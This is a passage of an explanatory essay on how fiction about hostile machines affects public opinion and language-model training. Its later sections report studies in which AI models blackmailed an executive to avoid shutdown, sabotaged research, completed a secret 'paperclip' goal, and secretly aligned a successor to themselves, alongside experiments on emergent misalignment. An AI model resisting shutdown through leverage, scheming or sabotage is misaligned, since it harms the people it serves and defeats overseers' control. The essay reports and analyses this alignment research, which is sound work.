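Most other evidence comes from surveys of how much science fiction people watch and what they think of a technology. In these surveys, viewers are often more enthusiastic than other people. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable for people. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support mind uploading. They also tended to support changing other planets, which the researchers attributed to how absorbed people became in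 what they watched. Total time spent watching films and television had no clear connection with any of these views, so the pattern seems specific to science fiction.

Both technologies go wrong in the machine wars. In *Horizon Forbidden West*, failed copies of human minds become Nemesis, and in Reynolds's novels a runaway terraforming machine takes the worlds that humans have just defended. Yet science fiction viewers were not the more hostile group, which suggests that frightening stories don't simply make people afraid. Perhaps even a grim story makes a technology seem possible and interesting. Earlier American surveys also linked science fiction viewing with support for artificial intelligence, gene editing and robotic space probes.

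These surveys measured people only once, so they can't show whether films change people's opinions or people choose films that suit the opinions they already have. Suppose, for example, that films about AI never change anyone's mind, and that 300 of 1,000 people worry about AI. Half of those 300 enjoy such films, perhaps because the subject already interests them, but only a fifth of the other 700 do. Then 150 of the 290 fans, or 52%, are worried, compared with 21% of everyone else. A survey would find worry more than twice as common among fans, even though the films had no effect on anyone's opinion.

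The same problem affects the 2024 survey's finding about enthusiastic viewers. A fondness for technology could lead people both to watch science fiction and to support mind uploading. The researchers controlled for age, sex, income, education, religion and politics, but not for attitudes to technology in general, which they did not measure. They also found that people who follow science news were more favourable to both technologies, but this too may reflect the kind of people who follow science news.

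Young and Carpenter's keen viewers were more hostile to weapons that pick their own targets, while the viewers in the 2024 study were friendlier to two other technologies, including a second life inside a computer. The general claim that science fiction makes people fear machines doesn't fit both results. People may just find the weapons harder to like.

### Headlines about the end of the world

Researchers have tested the effects of news warnings about AI better than the effects of films. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in April 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

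The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of such a catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The experimenters chose what each participant read, so the headlines must have caused the increase in fear.

Critics often complain that killer-machine stories misdirect public concern. Hermann worries that robots with red eyes distract people from biased police software, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that vivid but distant disasters leave the public badly prepared for nearer problems. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in what people worry about. Their experiments did not measure what people do, and a trade-off could still exist there, since a parliament has limited time.

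Headlines are a poor substitute for fiction, however, because they are presented as true and read in seconds, while a novel or television series takes many hours and is openly invented. The extra hours could make a story more influential, and its being invented could make it less so. The experiments on headlines can't show which matters more.

### Nobody has tested the stories in space

None of these studies examined a story about a machine hunting human survivors in space. The Budapest students talked about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, a television series mostly about near-future technology. Young and Carpenter tested the effects of reminders of popular films, and Hoes and Gilardi tested the effects of news. The surveys about support for space probes or for changing other planets measured science fiction viewing in general, without separating space adventures from laboratory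 thrillers.

The distant setting could affect how readers respond. Vicsek and Pinter point to research showing that people are less inclined to act on a threat that seems far away, and the students had already placed the machines a century or two in the future. Benford's Bishops live on another planet tens of thousands of years from now, which may make their enemy seem harmless. But readers who spend four hundred pages with one frightened family may also care more about what is chasing it than they would after watching a film set in Los Angeles.

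In a simple test, researchers could randomly assign readers to a story about a machine war in space, the same war on Earth, or a story with no machines. They would ask readers about AI immediately afterwards and again a month later, because an effect that fades overnight matters little. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups, they would need about 1,570 readers in each group, or about 4,700 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited twice that number, so the size is manageable, but paying thousands of people to read a novel would cost far more than showing them a headline.

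### The Terminator in every article

Campaigners on AI risk rarely doubt that films affect the public. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme on the future at the Future of Life Institute, says that when the institute began its campaign on AI, the Terminator appeared in every article about its work. She objects that people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real AI systems have no malice. Yudkowsky and Piper have made much the same complaint.

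The complaint is that the picture misleads people about the danger and makes them take it less seriously. The interviews give some support to the first claim, since *The Terminator* was the first image of a bad future to come to many students' minds. On the second, Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real warning because it resembles a film plot, just as the students dismissed the films as exaggerated.

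This is a plausible inference from what the students said, but Vicsek and Pinter did not test it. No student in the study read a serious warning and then rejected it for sounding like a film. The doom headlines in the Zurich experiments must have reminded some readers of films, and they still raised fear overall. A better test would show everyone the same article, illustrated with the Terminator for half of them and a data centre for the rest, and compare how seriously the two groups took it. Until someone runs that test, skluug's opposite suggestion, that experts lose trust by denying an obvious likeness, is about as well supported.

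Some campaigners would rather avoid mentioning extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, argues that direct appeals to extinction don't mobilise people, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. Jain's voters, who expect extinction but vote on other issues, fit this well. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would still require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, though, and the paper is about getting people to do more.

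The Future of Life Institute has tried to change the stories themselves. It runs a competition in which teams imagine good futures with AI, such as one where a central AI shares out goods fairly. With Hollywood, Health & Society, which works with screenwriters, and other partners, it also launched a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI, first held in 2022. Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a future they have never imagined, and Vicsek and Pinter later reached a similar conclusion in Budapest. No experiment has yet shown that such stories change anybody's mind. These stories also face the difficulty noticed by the student who mentioned drama. For example, the script that won the first contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, but its plot begins with a murder.

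## What AI models learn from stories of hostile machines

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learns from stories like *The Terminator* differently from a person, who can watch the film and decide that it exaggerates. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text that includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about films. To predict what a character will do next, the model needs some picture of that character, and after thousands of stories about computers it has one for the character "AI".

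Engineers commonly believe that fiction is rich enough to teach a model about almost any social situation, but the literary scholars Roland and So (2026) point out in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a fictional character could affect a finished product. On their account, a pretrained model can imitate a great many real and invented people and machines. Later training, called post-training, picks out one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The model draws on pretraining to fill in whatever post-training leaves unsettled about the assistant.

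Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a line about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips". The researchers find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's own training had encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI disasters. But the opening line already implied a secret goal, so the answer shows only which goal the model associates with a scheming AI. The paperclip machine also comes from Nick Bostrom's philosophy, not from a novel.

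### The blackmail test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a test in which the model worked for an invented company and could read its email. In the version retold in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down, and the AI learns from the inbox that he is having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Thubron's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* reports that it did so in up to 96% of runs and that models from other companies behaved similarly.

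A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had rewarded the behaviour by accident or whether it had spilled over from training in other skills. They settled on a third explanation, a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model a job, an email account and a threat. They suggest that the model, having no guidance for such a case, treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI in that story to do.

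One experiment supports the idea that a model can fall back on what it learned before post-training. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a different name than when it was called Claude. Post-training had linked good conduct to the name, so changing the name removed some of the protection. The experiment doesn't show what the model falls back on, which might be science fiction, news reports or stories about ruthless employees.

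Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the fallback. They had an AI write clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow the principles in Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly the length of a hundred novels, then gave it some ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model that had not been trained on the stories.

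A larger mixture combined documents about the constitution with many more stories, some of which described how an AI stays calm in a difficult conversation or sets a boundary. With this mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which part of the stories helped. They think the attention to psychological health mattered, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

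### What was measured and what was guessed

Kutasov and colleagues measured the fall from 65% to 19%, but their claim that science fiction caused the blackmail is a hypothesis. They write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they never trained a model without science fiction to see if it still blackmailed people. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if science fiction hadn't caused it.

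Another of their results makes stories look less important. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations cut the average misconduct rate on three tests from 22% to about 1%, although the conversations were not stories and the AI in them was never under threat. Training the model on scenarios like the test, with examples in which the AI behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained why the AI behaved well reduced it to about 3%.

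The model's reasoning also suggests a simpler explanation. In one run, it had been told to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it couldn't do so once decommissioned, so it should use the affair as leverage. This is Omohundro's argument for resisting shutdown. A model might have learned the argument from stories or worked it out from the situation.

Public accounts were less careful. On X, Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* narrowed this to fictional stories. The news site Silicon Canals corrected its own article on 3 October 2026, admitting that it had presented science fiction as a proven cause. It also warned against reading too much into newer models' near-zero blackmail rates, since those models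 may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining.

### Building models from nothing

Varying pretraining is the best way to find out what it does. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. The models were tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

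One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove nearly all discussion of AI, along with hostile thinking machines such as HAL. Others were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

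The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. One question came from a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model had to choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action.

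| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, since every question has two answers. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore close to guessing, and the rise to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model. The 74% is much stronger evidence, because guessing would be unlikely to produce it.

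The fall to 9% is the most impressive figure, but for each question in the first set, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The model did just as well on textbook questions for which they had written no documents, so it hadn't merely memorised answers. Those questions still posed the kinds of dilemma it had learned about, in the same multiple-choice format.

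Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one given good examples from 36 percentage points to about 25. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining ended up with a lower rate of bad behavior than the ordinary one, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn what bad conduct looks like before later training can easily remove it. If so, cutting all stories about hostile AIs from the training text could backfire.

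Tice and colleagues also tested fiction more directly, in an appendix. They wrote a friendly AI into out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast artificial companion, for example. The resulting 880 million tokens of stories helped far less than the documents written around the dilemmas. The researchers think this may be because most of a novel goes on plot, scenery and other characters. The same should hold for novels about machine wars. *Great Sky River* spends far more pages on the Bishops' hunger and quarrels than on how a mech makes decisions.

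### Replications and later training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a larger test of the same idea. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents about good or bad AIs, then trained them further in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, with smaller gaps. But in realistic chats, the copy that had read about bad AIs usually behaved about as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and both did at least as well as a copy that had read neither. In tests where the model acted on its own, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suspects that both kinds of document helped by drawing attention to AI conduct. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which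 good examples did better than bad ones.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a small amount of later training can override the effect of such reading. Its models had to choose a ship for a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained the same way except that 164 of the examples were replaced by ones that put profit first, followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it endorsed the charter as readily as the first.

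Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't yet show that such documents can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they note that AI companies' private methods may work better. Their result also gives less reason to worry about stories of hostile machines. If a few examples can undo the effect of 190 million tokens of good advice, later training might undo the influence of novels as easily, provided developers know which habits to correct.

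### Which villains would a chatbot copy?

Training a model to give subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for villain-like personas inside four openly available models. They found internal patterns of activity that grew stronger after such training. Artificially strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model produced hostile answers up to 62% of the time.

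The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring narratives about villainous characters and domination. Training models on those documents, which people had written, did not reliably make them hostile, so the experiment did not confirm that such stories cause misconduct. Models did reliably become hostile when trained on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material. A model can apparently learn about villains without behaving like one, and the danger grows when someone trains it to answer as a villain would.

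How closely a character resembles the chatbot also seems to matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts slipping harmful advice into friendly answers. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

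In another experiment, helpful characters had the odd habit of talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant picked up the bee habit far more than the crow habit, copying the characters most like it.

If this also holds for machine characters, which nobody has tested, the openly murderous berserkers would be a less harmful influence on a chatbot than HAL or the TechnoCore, which is a trusted adviser for centuries. The most dangerous stories for a model to learn from may be those in which the machine is a good assistant for most of the book.

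### Who is to blame?

Anthropic's phrase "internet text" covers not only novels but also journalism, forum posts and research by people trying to prevent disasters, some of which describes in detail how an AI might deceive its makers. Elon Musk replied to the company's announcement with "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, then added, "Maybe me too." None of these experiments separates the effect of fiction from that of warnings, or the effect of extermination stories from that of other stories about bad machines. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had described the general worry in a 2025 essay, said it was still "pretty hypothetical".

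Some critics think the explanation is too convenient. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* asks why the company can't take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity has written. The complaint is fair to the announcement, but less so to the study, which traces the failure to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training. Anthropic, not the novelists, trained the model on their books, gave it an email account and left that gap. Even if the model learned the behavior from science fiction, the company could change it with a few million tokens of better training.

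Others accept the explanation and want better stories. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares the situation to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly any good ones. Finn concludes that models need "stories about robots behaving well" as well as protection from hateful text. This advice doesn't depend on science fiction being the cause or require anyone to stop writing about berserkers, and it fits the finding that adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

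A direct test would pretrain one model on ordinary text, a second on the same text without fiction about machines that kill people, and a third on the same text without AI safety research. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 in computing, so a small laboratory could afford the test. But models that small can't use tools or follow a long email thread, so researchers could ask them about blackmail but couldn't test whether they would commit it.
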